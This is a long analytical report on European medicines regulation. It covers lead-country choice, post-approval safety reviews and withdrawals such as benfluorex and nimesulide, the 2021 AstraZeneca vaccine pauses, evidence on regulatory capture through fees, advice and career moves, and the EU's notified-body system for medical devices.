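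Companies with weak applications may also avoid countries that are likely to object. Referred applications that failed involved a median of 5.5 countries besides the lead, compared with eight for those that succeeded. Ebbers and colleagues had expected the opposite, because involving more countries creates more chances for disagreement. They suggest that companies anticipate objections and choose countries accordingly.

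The evidence on lead countries is mixed. The five popular agencies accounted for 77% of referrals but only 69% of authorizations, which implies that other countries disputed their work about one and a half times as often as other agencies' work. This comparison is rough because the index also includes authorizations from other years, and the popular agencies may have handled more difficult applications. However, about 16% of the popular agencies' referred applications failed, compared with 26% for all other agencies, even with Denmark included among the popular ones.

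The dispute process also makes a lenient lead agency less attractive, because a refusal in arbitration applies in every country where the company has applied. This deterrent depends on companies expecting the other countries to look closely, so it is weak if those countries rarely do. The most direct test of harm to patients would be to compare safety and quality problems after approval in similar generics with different lead countries, but no published study appears to have done this.

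## Who detects a dangerous drug after approval, and how quickly is it removed everywhere?

Some dangers appear only after approval, whichever agency assessed the drug. Trials rarely include more than a few thousand patients, so they will usually miss a reaction that affects one user in 20,000. Doctors and patients have to notice it later, and a regulator has to act on their reports. In Europe the EMA pools these reports, and since 2012 one EU committee has reviewed serious safety concerns about drugs from every approval route. In the 12 years up to 2012, individual countries had already acted against almost half of the drugs that left the market after a joint review.

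### From a doctor's suspicion to a European review

Doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has caused harm can report it to the national agency or the company. Agencies and companies pass the reports to EudraVigilance, a database the EMA has run since 2001. Assessors look for reactions reported more often with one drug than with others and investigate the unusual ones.

The reports are weak evidence on their own. They don't show how many people took the drug, and Lane and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than one reaction in ten is reported. Yet regulators depend on them. Case reports were part of the evidence for 17 of the 18 removals that Lane and colleagues studied, and for 18 of the 19 EU-wide withdrawals that McNaughton and colleagues listed.

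Pooling reports across countries helps most when a reaction is rare. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one user in 20,000, and doctors report one case in ten. In a country with 200,000 users, ten people fall ill and the national agency can expect one report. Its chance of receiving three or more, enough to look like a pattern, is about 8%. If 4 million people take the drug across the EU, the shared database should receive about 20 reports. But pooling helps little with a reaction that looks like a common illness, because few doctors anywhere will suspect the drug.

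The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee reviews these concerns for the EU. Each member country appoints a member, and the Commission adds six independent scientists and representatives of patients and health professionals. Until July 2012 the CHMP did this work, so the committee that had recommended a centrally approved drug also judged whether its recommendation had been a mistake. The CHMP still gives the final opinion on such drugs, but it now starts from the new committee's recommendation.

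### Where the reviews began

*Benefit-risk reassessment of medicines* (Bouvy, Huinink and De Bruin, 2016) examined all 73 safety and effectiveness reviews of marketed drugs that the CHMP completed between 2001 and 2012. Most ended with the drug still on sale. In the 61 reviews that concerned a single substance, the committee left two drugs unchanged and altered the conditions of use for 39. The paper reports 19 removals in all. Nine of those drugs had been on sale for more than 20 years, and six for five years or less.

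The study's table of suspended and withdrawn drugs has 20 entries. One covers only the syrup form of an epilepsy drug whose tablets stayed on sale. Nine of the 20 reviews followed a suspension or withdrawal in one country.

| Drug | Use | First authorized | Who acted first | EU committee's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veralipride | Hot flushes | 1979 | Spain, 2005 | 2007 |
| Carisoprodol | Back pain | 1959 | Norway, 2007 | 2007 |
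| Clobutinol | Cough | 1961 | Germany, 2007 | 2007 |
| Iodocasein with thiamine | Obesity | 1955 | Italy, 2009 | 2009 |
| Propacetamol | Pain and fever | Not given | France, year not given | 2009 |
| Benfluorex | Diabetes | 1974 | France, 2009 | 2010 |
| Bufexamac | Skin inflammation | 1975 | Germany, year not given | 2010 |
| Buflomedil | Poor circulation in the legs | 1975 | France, 2011 | 2011 |
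| Meprobamate | Anxiety | 1970 | France, 2011 | 2012 |

Two more reviews arose from national assessments that had not resulted in a suspension. British assessors had examined reports of liver damage from lumiracoxib, and several countries had reviewed dextropropoxyphene and reached different conclusions.

The count of nine partly reflects the law, which already required a joint review whenever a country suspended a drug on safety grounds. Iodocasein and propacetamol were also sold in only one country, so there was nothing to remove elsewhere. But the law does not explain why one country acted before the others, which could have requested a review themselves.

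All eight drugs with a known date came onto the market long before the centralized procedure existed. None of the table's centrally authorized drugs, such as rimonabant and rosiglitazone, left the market because a country had suspended it first. National agencies were thus most useful as a check on old drugs that nobody had assessed to modern standards. For example, when Germany's withdrawal of bufexamac forced a review, the committee concluded that no good study had shown that the drug worked.

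### Benfluorex

In the 1960s the French company Servier developed benfluorex while looking for appetite suppressants that were related to amphetamine but lacked its stimulant effects. France authorized the drug in 1974, and two years later Servier began selling it as Mediator, for use alongside diet in people with high blood fats or diabetes. *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), a report by three government inspectors for the French health minister, reconstructs the drug's history.

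The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which is also the main active product of fenfluramine, an older Servier appetite suppressant. At the recommended doses, both drugs produced about the same blood levels of norfenfluramine. The inspectors concluded that everyone who took Mediator during its 33 years on sale had in effect been taking norfenfluramine.

In 1995 an international study linked appetite suppressants, particularly the fenfluramines, to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and deadly disease of the lung arteries. The French drug agency restricted the fenfluramines but not benfluorex, which it did not classify as an appetite suppressant. The health ministry did classify it as one that year, and banned pharmacists from using it in medicines they mixed themselves. Servier's benfluorex tablets stayed on sale, even after France suspended the fenfluramines in 1997.

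In 1998 Italy's agency raised the drug with a European working group on drug safety and supplied detailed reports on the toxicity of norfenfluramine. The group discussed the drug repeatedly without reaching a decision. PharmTech's *Drug Scandal Shocks France*, citing the newspaper Le Figaro, reports that France and Italy jointly led the inquiry. In 1999 French doctors reported one patient with a damaged heart valve and another with pulmonary arterial hypertension. The French agency's drug-safety unit asked for a faster review. The inspectors could find no reply to that request, and they believe France should have withdrawn the drug that year.

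In 2003 Spain told the EMA about another valve case. Servier then let its authorizations in Spain and Italy lapse, and later told The Lancet (2011) that this was because sales there were too low. Irène Frachon, a French lung specialist who later helped expose the drug's dangers, suspects that Servier wanted to avoid a forced withdrawal that could have spread to other countries.

A Spanish suspension would have forced the EU to review benfluorex everywhere, but the company's decision not to renew its Spanish licence did not. When a French member of the European Parliament later asked the EMA why it had raised no alert, its acting head answered that the law provided for one only after a country had suspended or withdrawn a drug, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La responsabilité de l'Agence européenne du médicament pointée du doigt*. That answer is only partly convincing, because the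 law also allowed a joint review of any nationally approved drug whose safety was a concern for the EU as a whole, and in 11 years nobody asked for one.

Benfluorex stayed on the French market for six more years. The evidence that ended its sales came largely from outside the agency. Frachon found that an unusual number of patients with valve disease at her hospital in Brest had taken it. The national health insurer studied more than a million people with diabetes and found that benfluorex users were about three times as likely to be hospitalized for certain heart complications. A Servier trial that regulators had requested also found valve problems.

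France suspended benfluorex from 30 November 2009, and Portugal soon recalled it. A joint review led by a French and a Portuguese assessor opened on 2 December, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Perguntas e respostas relativas à retirada dos medicamentos contendo benfluorex*. The committee found that the drug did little for diabetes and carried a risk of valve disease, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Benfluorex*, and the Commission ordered it withdrawn across the EU on 14 June 2010. The formal procedure took 194 days and began 11 years after Italy first raised the alarm. Estimates of deaths from the drug range from 500 to 2,000.

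The inspectors also described close ties between the French agency and the industry. A representative of the drug makers' association sat on the agency's committees, and the inspectors wrote of an "institutionalised cooperation with the pharmaceutical industry," as quoted by the independent drug bulletin Prescrire. They learned that people linked to Servier had pressured those documenting the drug's toxicity, and the inspectors gave the evidence to prosecutors. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, a scholarly review, reports that the inspectors found conflicts of interest played a large part in the delay.

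In their summary, however, the inspectors put more weight on other causes. They held Servier's conduct largely responsible for what happened, and blamed the failure of side-effect monitoring mainly on a weak public health culture that gave drugs the benefit of the doubt. They also warned against generalizing from one case. Servier complained that they had not let it give its side. In December 2023 the Paris appeal court found the company guilty of charges that included deception, manslaughter and fraud, according to Prescrire International's *Mediator° disaster* (2024). Servier said it would appeal to France's highest court.

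The EU has since narrowed the legal gap. Under the 2012 rules, a country must start an urgent joint review both when it is considering a suspension and when it learns that a company has stopped selling a drug or let an authorization lapse because of safety concerns. An amendment later that year required companies to give their reasons for doing either. A company that gives a commercial reason, as Servier did, could still avoid the automatic review unless a regulator challenged that reason.

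### Nimesulide

Bouvy and colleagues' table of removals cannot include cases in which a country acted and the EU committee disagreed. The clearest such case is the painkiller nimesulide. Finland and Spain stopped its sale in 2002 because of liver damage. Ireland did so in 2007, after its liver transplant unit reported six patients who needed transplants after taking the drug. The committee reviewed nimesulide in 2003, 2007 and 2011 and kept it on sale each time with tighter conditions. The 2007 review limited treatment to 15 days, and the 2011 review ended its use for osteoarthritis.

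As a result, nimesulide disappeared from Finland, Spain, Ireland and Belgium but stayed legal in 15 other countries, although every agency could read the same three reviews. If the committee was right, patients in those four countries lost only one painkiller among many. If it was wrong, patients in the other 15 ran a risk of liver failure that they could have avoided by taking something else. When good alternatives exist, mistakenly removing a drug does much less harm than mistakenly keeping it, so removing nimesulide is easy to defend even if the committee read the evidence correctly.

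An EU review can overturn a national suspension. In 2013 France suspended an acne drug, a combination of cyproterone and ethinylestradiol, because of blood clots. The new EU safety committee reviewed the drug and concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks for some women, and France had to let it back onto the market.

### How long a removal takes

Lane and colleagues studied 18 medicines and found a median of 204.5 days from the start of a review to the decision. Of the 14 EU-wide removals, eight took between 93 and 202 days and the other six took between 461 and 756. The gap may reflect the short deadlines that apply to urgent reviews but not to ordinary ones. The quickest removal was of nicotinic acid with laropiprant, a centrally approved drug, and the slowest was of ketoconazole, an antifungal that had been on sale since 1980.

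One aim of the 2012 reform was faster decisions. Decision times fell slightly between 2012 and 2016, but the drop could be due to chance, and nobody has published comparable figures for earlier years. The new committee's verdicts also look similar to the CHMP's. About 30% of its reviews in its first 18 months ended in withdrawal, according to an analysis that Bouvy and colleagues cite, compared with 26% of the CHMP's reviews in 2001–2012.

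These figures leave out the wait before a review begins. By this measure benfluorex was a normal case, because its 194 days were slightly under the later median and the 11 years of inaction don't count. A regulator could improve its median by opening reviews late, when the evidence is overwhelming and the decision is easy.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), a worldwide study, found a median of six years between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, with no consistent improvement over time. Earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since a single case report rarely justifies a withdrawal.

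Even after one country had acted, others often did not. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Some of the 179 may have been sold nowhere else, like iodocasein in Italy. Limited availability less easily explains the differences between continents. European countries withdrew 309 of the products and African countries 63, and harmful drugs tended to stay on sale longer in Africa. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this partly to weak monitoring, and cite a World Health Organization estimate that only 4% of African countries have even moderately developed systems. Those countries had full legal authority to remove a drug, but most lacked the staff and data to know when to do so.

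### Warnings that differ between countries

Countries do not always issue the same warning letters to doctors, even for centrally approved drugs. Zeitoun and colleagues found at least one published warning or withdrawal for 53 such drugs. All four agencies in their study had published a notice for only 17 of them, three agencies for 25, two for six, and one for five.

The Spanish agency accounts for much of the gap. Across all 185 medicines in the study, France and the Netherlands agreed 96% of the time on whether there was anything to announce, while France and Spain agreed 83% of the time. The study could count only what the agencies posted on their websites, so it may have missed some letters sent to doctors. The websites were unreliable. When the maker of the sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa withdrew it worldwide in 2011, only two of the four agencies recorded the withdrawal.

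When at least two agencies published the same notice, the median time between the first and the last was only 13 days. The British agency published before the French agency in 52 of the 63 cases they had in common. For centrally approved drugs, then, countries differed more seriously in whether they published a warning than in when they published it.

### The AstraZeneca pauses of March 2021

Several countries paused use of the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine within days, against the EMA's advice. The EU had approved the vaccine centrally in January 2021. Denmark paused its use on 11 March after reports of blood clots, one of them fatal, and Norway and Iceland followed the same day. Governments could do this without changing the EU authorization because they ran the vaccination campaigns.

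The EMA answered that there had been 30 reports of clots among almost 5 million vaccinated people, no more than would be normal in the general population. This was correct for all clots combined, but the total masked an excess of one rare type. German assessors had seven reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, when they would have expected about one among the 1.6 million people vaccinated in Germany. Most of the seven people also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Germany paused the vaccine on 15 March, and France, Italy and Spain did the same that day.

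On 18 March the EU safety committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and that it did not raise the overall risk of clots but might be linked to the rare kind. Most countries that had paused it resumed within days. On 7 April, less than four weeks after Denmark's decision, the committee added the rare clots to the list of possible side effects.

The pauses probably sped up this work. The committee knew of 18 cases of the brain clots on 16 March and 62 on 22 March. Part of the increase must have come from doctors who now knew what to look for, since so many new cases could hardly have occurred in six days. Doctors who recognized the condition also learned to avoid treating it with heparin, the usual drug for clots. The shared database then brought together scattered cases of a condition that affected roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000, which no single country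 could have done quickly.

The pauses delayed vaccinations during a new wave of infections, and confidence in the vaccine fell. In a YouGov poll taken around the time of the pauses, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people called the vaccine unsafe, up 15 and 18 percentage points from February. The poll cannot separate the effect of the pauses from that of the clots, which would have made news anyway. But halting a vaccine on Monday and resuming it on Friday sends a confusing message, and for older people in particular, Covid-19 was much more dangerous than the clots.

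Countries later reached different decisions from the same evidence. Germany limited the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over, and France to those aged 55 and over. Denmark stopped using it in April, when infections were low and other vaccines were available. Those choices were reasonable, since the benefit of a vaccine depends on how likely people are to catch the disease. The EMA acknowledged this later that month when it published estimates of benefit and risk by age and infection rate to help governments decide.

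### What pooled monitoring and separate agencies each contribute

Central monitoring works best when cases are few and scattered, as with the vaccine, and when a removal has to apply everywhere. After the EU revokes an authorization, no country can keep the drug on sale, whereas 15 countries kept selling nimesulide. The advantage of separate agencies is that one may act on a suspicion most of the others do not yet share. Without France's suspension of benfluorex, the joint review might have come even later.

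Italy and Spain, however, suspected benfluorex years before France acted, but their suspicions had no effect because neither country suspended the drug. Independent detection protects patients elsewhere only if the country that notices a danger takes action that other countries must respond to. The 2012 rules make that easier, because a country that raises a concern can now force a review of any drug, whichever route approved it. They also avoid the unilateralist's curse, because the most worried agency can start a review but cannot decide the result for everyone.

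After December 2028, nearly all new drugs will need central approval. A country will still be able to halt one, but only until the EU institutions have ruled. Early warnings will depend on whether national agencies keep enough safety staff to spot a problem and are willing to act before the EU committee does.

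## Does centralization reduce the industry's influence over regulators?

The benfluorex case showed how close a national agency can be to the companies it regulates. A committee drawn from every EU country should be harder for one company to win over, and a company using the centralized procedure does not choose who leads its assessment. But the EMA depends on company fees as much as most national agencies do, and it advises companies on the trials it will later judge. Centralization seems to weaken one source of influence, competition between agencies for applications, but leave most of the others in place.

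### Telling capture from cooperation

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Companies want faster reviews, but patients also benefit from them if the drugs are as safe as before. Regulators also have to deal with companies, which run the trials and hold the data. Contact, payment and speed are therefore weak evidence of capture on their own. For each common channel of influence, the table gives an innocent explanation and a finding that would point to capture instead.

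| Channel | Innocent explanation | Finding that would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Companies pay for work done on their behalf | Agencies accept weaker evidence as they come to depend on fees |
| Shared experts | Few people know the field | Experts paid by a company vote its way more often than colleagues who read the same file |
| Career moves | Companies need people who know the rules | Reviewers are more lenient toward companies that later hire them |
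| Advice before an application | Companies run better trials | Assessors who gave the advice approve weaker drugs than assessors new to the drug |
| Secrecy | Companies have real trade secrets | Agencies withhold safety information that has no commercial value |
| Competition between agencies | Agencies work more efficiently | Drugs assessed by the agencies that attract most applications do worse after approval |

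Most published evidence shows that a channel exists. Much less of it shows that the channel changed a decision.

### Competition for fees

Since January 1998, companies have had to use one of the European approval routes to sell a new drug in more than one EU country. In one of these routes, mutual recognition, the company picks a national agency to lead the procedure, and that agency earns a fee. Abraham and Lewis (1999) argued in *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* that this turned national agencies into competitors that had to advertise themselves as the fastest.

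Abraham and Lewis drew on 42 interviews with regulators and company staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. At least half of the regulators interviewed feared that common safety standards and competition over approval speed threatened public health, with the Swedes the most anxious. Most of the industry interviewees expected no harm. Abraham and Lewis could not check either view because the agencies kept their procedures secret. In a book published the following year, *Regulating Medicines in Europe*, they argued that the drive for faster approvals in a single market had come to outweigh drug safety and regulators' independence.

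Davis and Abraham (2013) summarize the book's data on review times in *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*. In the 1980s a division of the British health department licensed drugs, and fees covered about 60% of its costs. The government replaced it with an agency funded entirely by fees and led by a director from the drug industry. In 1989 companies objected to paying as much as £50,000 for a license without being assured of quicker reviews, and the director set a target to cut processing times by 24% within a year. By 1993 the time for a new drug had fallen from 154 working days to 67, and the number of new drugs licensed each year had risen from 57 to 77. Sweden created a new agency in 1990, raised its fees and cut approval times by more than half between 1989 and 1993. Germany replaced its agency in 1994 and had halved its approval times by 1996.

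Companies evidently paid for speed and got it. But the British and Swedish reductions came before mutual recognition became binding in 1995, so competition for European applications can hardly have been the main cause. *Making regulation responsive to commercial interests* (Abraham, 2002) dates the industry's excessive influence to the previous 15 years, so that influence also began well before the new routes. National governments that wanted industry to pay for regulation could have produced the same result without competition between agencies.

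Faster reviews are also not necessarily weaker. In the ten years to 1986, British license applications rose by 87% while the staff who handled them grew by 9%. An office that understaffed would speed up once it had money to hire, whatever its standards. A better sign of capture is that in 1993 the Swedish agency, at the industry's request, stopped publishing its rejections of applications, which helped companies and left doctors knowing less.

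Feick agrees that competition between national agencies shortened approval times, but found little evidence that European procedures protected health less well. He warned that secrecy and inconsistent records made even the hard data unreliable. He also found the largest time savings in the centralized procedure. National agencies still compete there, because they receive part of the fee when they lead an assessment. But the committee assigns the work, so an agency that wants more of it has to impress other regulators instead of attracting companies, as it would in the national routes.

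### Why a committee might be harder to capture

Gehring and Krapohl (2007), in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control*, argue that the EU committee is hard for industry to influence. A company has to convince experts trained in many national traditions. Any expert who loses a vote can alert the Commission or a national government, and either can delay the decision. The committee has also limited its own discretion by publishing detailed guidelines, 146 of which were in force in June 2003, so it needs a good reason to favor one company over another.

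The European Parliament had wanted independent scientists on the committee instead of officials from national agencies. Gehring and Krapohl argue that this could have made the committee more independent of governments but less independent of industry. An average application ran to about 250,000 pages, more than any individual can check, so scientists without an agency behind them would have had to rely on their own institutes, which may take money from drug companies.

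Gehring and Krapohl's evidence is the committee's record. It issued 242 opinions between 1995 and the end of 2002, and only 23 went to a majority vote. By May 2001 the Commission had not departed from any of its opinions. They read this as agreement among scientists who know that their collective reputation depends on sound work. But the record would look the same if most members followed the two lead assessors and nobody above the committee checked the result. Gehring and Krapohl report that neither the Commission nor the committee of government representatives had scientific staff to examine the opinions.

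How much protection the committee gives therefore depends on the lead assessors. The European Commission's 2020 study found that a few countries supply a large share of them. A company that persuades both lead teams may have little left to do to win approval. Persuading two teams is still harder than persuading one lead agency that the company chose itself. But the reward, the whole EU market, is also larger, so a company has reason to spend more on winning it.

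Access to the courts favors industry under every approval route. A company can sue over a refusal because the decision is addressed to it. Patients and doctors can rarely sue over an approval because they usually cannot show that it concerns them individually, although a national government can sue in their place. In 2000 the Commission withdrew the authorizations of several old appetite suppressants after the EMA's committee changed its mind about them. The manufacturers sued and won in 2002 because the committee had reassessed the drugs without new scientific evidence. An agency that expects lawsuits only from companies has a reason to approve a drug when it is unsure and to leave old approvals in place.

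The early history of the centralized procedure offers some evidence against capture. Davis and Abraham report that the share of centralized applications that failed rose from 11% in 1995 to 41% in 1998. They think this high failure rate was probably why only about 60% of new active substances used the centralized route by the early 2000s. The failure rate fell to between 21% and 27% in 1999–2001. Companies may have learned to prepare better applications, but the agency also had a motive to be more lenient because it was losing applications. The EU reduced that motive in 2005 and 2008, when it made the centralized route compulsory for more kinds of drug.

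Companies can also influence the law that the committee applies. The industry had asked for a central agency with a 210-day limit and got both. Until 2010, the Commission department that promoted trade and industry was also responsible for drug law. In a survey before the 2004 reform, 70% of regulators outside the Commission opposed wider use of approvals based on incomplete data, while 63% of companies wanted it. The reform nevertheless called for a new conditional authorization, based on less trial data than normal, for innovative drugs in the centralized procedure. This does not prove capture, since patients with rare diseases had welcomed the existing exceptions and elected governments adopted the law. But a single EU route lets companies lobby over one set of rules, and any concession they win applies in every member country.

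### How much regulators depend on company fees

*From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, compared six regulators. Its fee figures are for 2021 or the 2020–2021 financial year, and those for the United States and Canada cover only the budget for human drugs.

| Regulator | Budget from industry fees | Decisions that were approvals | Covid-19 vaccine advisers who declared financial conflicts |
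|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 50% |
| EU (EMA) | 89% | 88% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 32% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 75% |
| United States (FDA) | 65% | 69% | Under 10% |
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 0% |

The two agencies least dependent on fees also approved the smallest shares of applications, which fits the worry that fees make regulators more lenient. But the EMA relied more on fees than the British agency and approved a smaller share. Five agencies are too few to establish a pattern, and the approval share also depends on how many weak applications companies withdraw before a decision. The FDA's figure covers only its main drug center.

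The EMA has become more dependent on industry fees since it opened in 1995, when they supplied 20% of its income according to Demasi and 28% according to Davis and Abraham. In 2002 some members of its main committee published an open letter that unsuccessfully asked for this share to be reduced. National agencies' reliance on fees already varied widely in 1995, from 50% of income in Germany to 100% in the UK.

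Relying on fees for a high share of its income does not by itself put an agency under companies' power. A company pays for the assessment whether or not its drug is approved, and if the centralized route is compulsory, it cannot apply to another regulator instead. The agency still has some financial interest in approval, because it collects annual fees only on authorized drugs.

The FDA has no domestic rivals, but it can still come under pressure through its funding. The 1992 law that lets it charge companies fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the industry negotiates performance targets with the agency, and in the early rounds patient groups could comment only after the two sides had agreed. The law restricted the fees to reviewing new drugs and required the FDA to keep up its own spending on reviews. As a result, staff doing other work, including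 safety monitoring and inspections, fell from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000. Over the same period, the share of applications the FDA approved rose from about 60% to 80%. In a 2003 government investigation, 58% of responding reviewers thought six months was too short for a thorough review of a priority drug.

Companies pay most of the EMA's costs, but they have less leverage over it because EU legislation sets its fees without a five-year expiry date and lets the agency spend them on any of its work. A new regulation, which the European Commission proposed alongside its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), replaced two older fee regulations and has applied since January 2025. It bases fees, and the payments that national agencies receive for their assessments, on the estimated cost of the work. If the estimates are accurate, a national agency gains little from winning an extra assessment, which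 should weaken the rivalry that Abraham and Lewis described.

### Advice before an application

A company planning a trial can ask the EMA whether the design will produce the evidence the agency needs. Requests for this advice rose from 332 in 2010 to 471 in 2017, according to the Commission's study. In July 2017 the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU bodies conduct themselves, opened an inquiry into whether the advice could bias the later approval decision. The inquiry ended two years later with the *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*.

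When a company asks for scientific advice, two coordinators from the scientific advice group prepare the answer, the whole group discusses it, and the CHMP adopts it. About a fifth of the group's members also sit on the CHMP. In roughly 10% of the evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two lead assessors had earlier been a coordinator for the same drug, and in one case each year both had.

The European Medicines Agency (2017) defended the practice in its reply to the Ombudsman's opening letter. It said that EU law requires it to give advice, that good advice spares patients useless trials, and that about 30 committee members discuss each drug, so no single person decides. It later added that the advice binds neither side and that experts in some fields are too scarce to exclude from either role. It also noted that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to win approval, compared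 with 25% of all companies.

That last difference has three possible explanations. Companies that follow advice may run better trials, or assessors may find it hard to reject a trial that they or their colleagues helped to design. Careful companies are also more likely to follow advice and to succeed anyway. A better test would compare drugs whose lead assessor had given the advice with drugs whose lead assessor had not, but the first group is small. If the EMA evaluates about 100 drugs a year and a tenth of them are in that group, it would take more than ten years to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 75% to 85%.

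The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was concerned about the risk of both actual and apparent bias. She reasoned that someone who has given specific advice may be reluctant to contradict it, and that the lead assessors' drafts shape the committee's debate. She wanted the EMA to separate the advising and assessing roles as far as possible, to ensure that at least one lead assessor had no earlier contact with the company about the drug, and to publish its reasons when it could not avoid an overlap. Nearly all the national agencies and industry representatives who answered her consultation thought the existing safeguards were adequate, but many civil society groups and academics disagreed.

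During the inquiry, the EMA began publishing summaries of the questions companies had asked about each approved drug. It still keeps the advice itself confidential until it finishes its assessment.

National agencies also give companies early advice, and many have opened innovation offices to do so. In the decentralized procedure, a company can take advice from a national agency and then choose that agency to lead its assessment. This arrangement looks more open to bias than the one the Ombudsman criticized, but her inquiry could not examine it because her powers cover only EU institutions.

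### Advisers and career moves

The best evidence that financial ties affect votes comes from the United States. Demasi reports that Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15 years of FDA advisory committees and found that members with financial interests only in the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for the drug. Differences between drugs cannot explain this, because committee members all see the same application. But companies may hire experts who already like their drugs, in which case the payment did not cause the vote.

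Payments can also come after the approval decision. A 2019 review, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, reports that 66 of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drug approvals later received money from drug companies, and that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs went on to work or consult for the industry. Nine of the ten people who led the FDA between 2006 and 2019 took positions linked to drug companies, according to Demasi. These figures don't show whether the reviewers had been lenient. A study could test this by checking whether reviewers who later moved to a company had recommended approval more often than colleagues who reviewed similar drugs and stayed.

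Less is known about Europe. Demasi notes a lack of research comparing advisers' conflicts of interest across countries. In the BMJ's comparison, 3% of the EMA's vaccine committee declared a financial conflict, against 32% in the UK and 75% in Japan. These figures fit Gehring and Krapohl's argument for staffing committees with officials instead of outside scientists, although agencies may differ in what they ask members to declare. The EMA also publishes its experts' declarations and can bar an expert from a discussion or a vote.

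Declarations of interests do not cover later careers. National agencies can also recruit from industry. The British agency, for example, was headed from 2013 to 2019 by a former SmithKline Beecham executive, who joined the board of a biotechnology company after leaving. Because the EMA's assessors come from national agencies, centralization does not protect the EU from such moves between industry and regulators, but it does limit the effect of any one move.

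The EMA also relies on companies for information. Of the six agencies, only the American and Japanese ones routinely obtain data on individual patients, while the others mostly work from company summaries. Adding committee members would not help if the summary they all read is misleading. The EMA publishes much of the clinical data it receives, so outside researchers can check some of its judgments, which Abraham and Lewis could not do in the 1990s.

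### Reputation as a restraint

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote the studies of FDA deadlines, offers a reason why an agency may resist companies even when they fund it. An agency wants to protect its reputation, which suffers if it approves a dangerous drug or if patients blame it for delaying a useful one. In Carpenter's account, as Davis and Abraham summarize it, patients do more than companies to make delay politically damaging, and the FDA sped up its reviews because AIDS activists had made slowness embarrassing.

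Davis and Abraham dispute this account of who drove the change. They found no sign that patients in Britain, Sweden or Germany had asked for faster reviews. In the United States, a coalition of more than 100 patient organizations, including many former AIDS campaigners, opposed much of the further loosening that Congress proposed in the mid-1990s. Davis and Abraham also argue that what helps an agency's reputation may not help patients' health. An agency can earn praise for approving a drug quickly and escape blame if the harm appears only years later.

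Carpenter also describes how cooperation can turn into capture. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, a 2018 study of drug policy in several countries, he calls the effect "corrosive" when repeated contact with companies gradually changes how regulators see their task and leads them to relax the rules. This can happen without anyone offering a bribe or a job.

Reputation probably restrains the EMA more than it restrains a national agency leading a decentralized procedure. When a new drug fails after central approval, it is clear which committee recommended it. If a generic assessed in Denmark harms patients in Portugal, few of them will know that a Danish agency assessed it. The Danish agency may care more about its reputation among companies, which decide whether it gets more work, and among other agencies, which can object to its assessments. But a single prominent body also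 has more to lose by admitting a mistake, and the EMA's separate safety committee should reduce the risk that it avoids doing so.

### Comparing capture between the routes

None of these studies compares capture in the centralized procedure with capture in the national routes. Abraham and Lewis interviewed people about both but could not examine decisions, Gehring and Krapohl analyzed only the central committee, and the best data on advisers and careers come from the FDA. The evidence therefore supports only a limited conclusion. The centralized procedure stops companies from choosing their assessor and makes decisions easier for outsiders to examine. However, it does not reduce the regulator's reliance on fees, and it makes the advice and rules of a single body more valuable to influence. Whether it reduces industry influence overall is unknown.

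The same national agencies work in both routes, so researchers could compare the routes directly using generics, which can go through either. They could count how many serious objections an agency raises when the EMA's committee has appointed it and when a company has chosen it. If an agency is consistently softer on the companies that choose it, competition for applications is affecting its judgment. The study would need to account for differences between the products and for the second lead assessor in the centralized procedure, whose presence might make the first more careful. It would also need the assessors' first draft reports, since later versions reflect other countries' comments. The comparison will still be possible under the new EU law, because generic makers will be able to choose their route after December 2028.

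## What do medical devices and separate American and European reviews add?

Every European drug route relies on public agencies. For medical devices, the EU lets companies hire a private firm to certify their products, while the United States has one public agency, the FDA, review them. Comparing the two systems gives some idea of what happens when approval becomes a paid service with competing suppliers. Drugs allow a different comparison because the FDA and the EMA separately review many of the same new drugs, and a company that wants to sell in both markets has to satisfy both agencies.

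### Approval as a paid service

A company that develops a new stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open, needs a CE mark to sell it in the EU. The mark certifies that the device meets EU requirements. The company applies to a notified body, usually a commercial organization that a national government has authorized to certify devices. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, counted more than 70 notified bodies. The company can choose any that covers its type of device, and pays it for the assessment. With the mark, the company can sell the stent in every member country.

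European medical device certification is the closest real example of a system in which approval from any one of many bodies opens the whole market. Under the national drug routes, when Denmark assesses a blood pressure tablet, the other countries can object before sales begin. With devices, governments supervise the notified bodies that issue certificates, but they don't normally review individual certificates in advance.

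Grennan and Town trace the difference between the two systems to their histories. The US passed its device law in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured several thousand women. The EU wrote its main device law in 1993, after a long and frustrating attempt to harmonize drug approval, and wanted to avoid duplicate government reviews. The EU has also used this model for toys, pressure vessels and, more recently, some AI systems.

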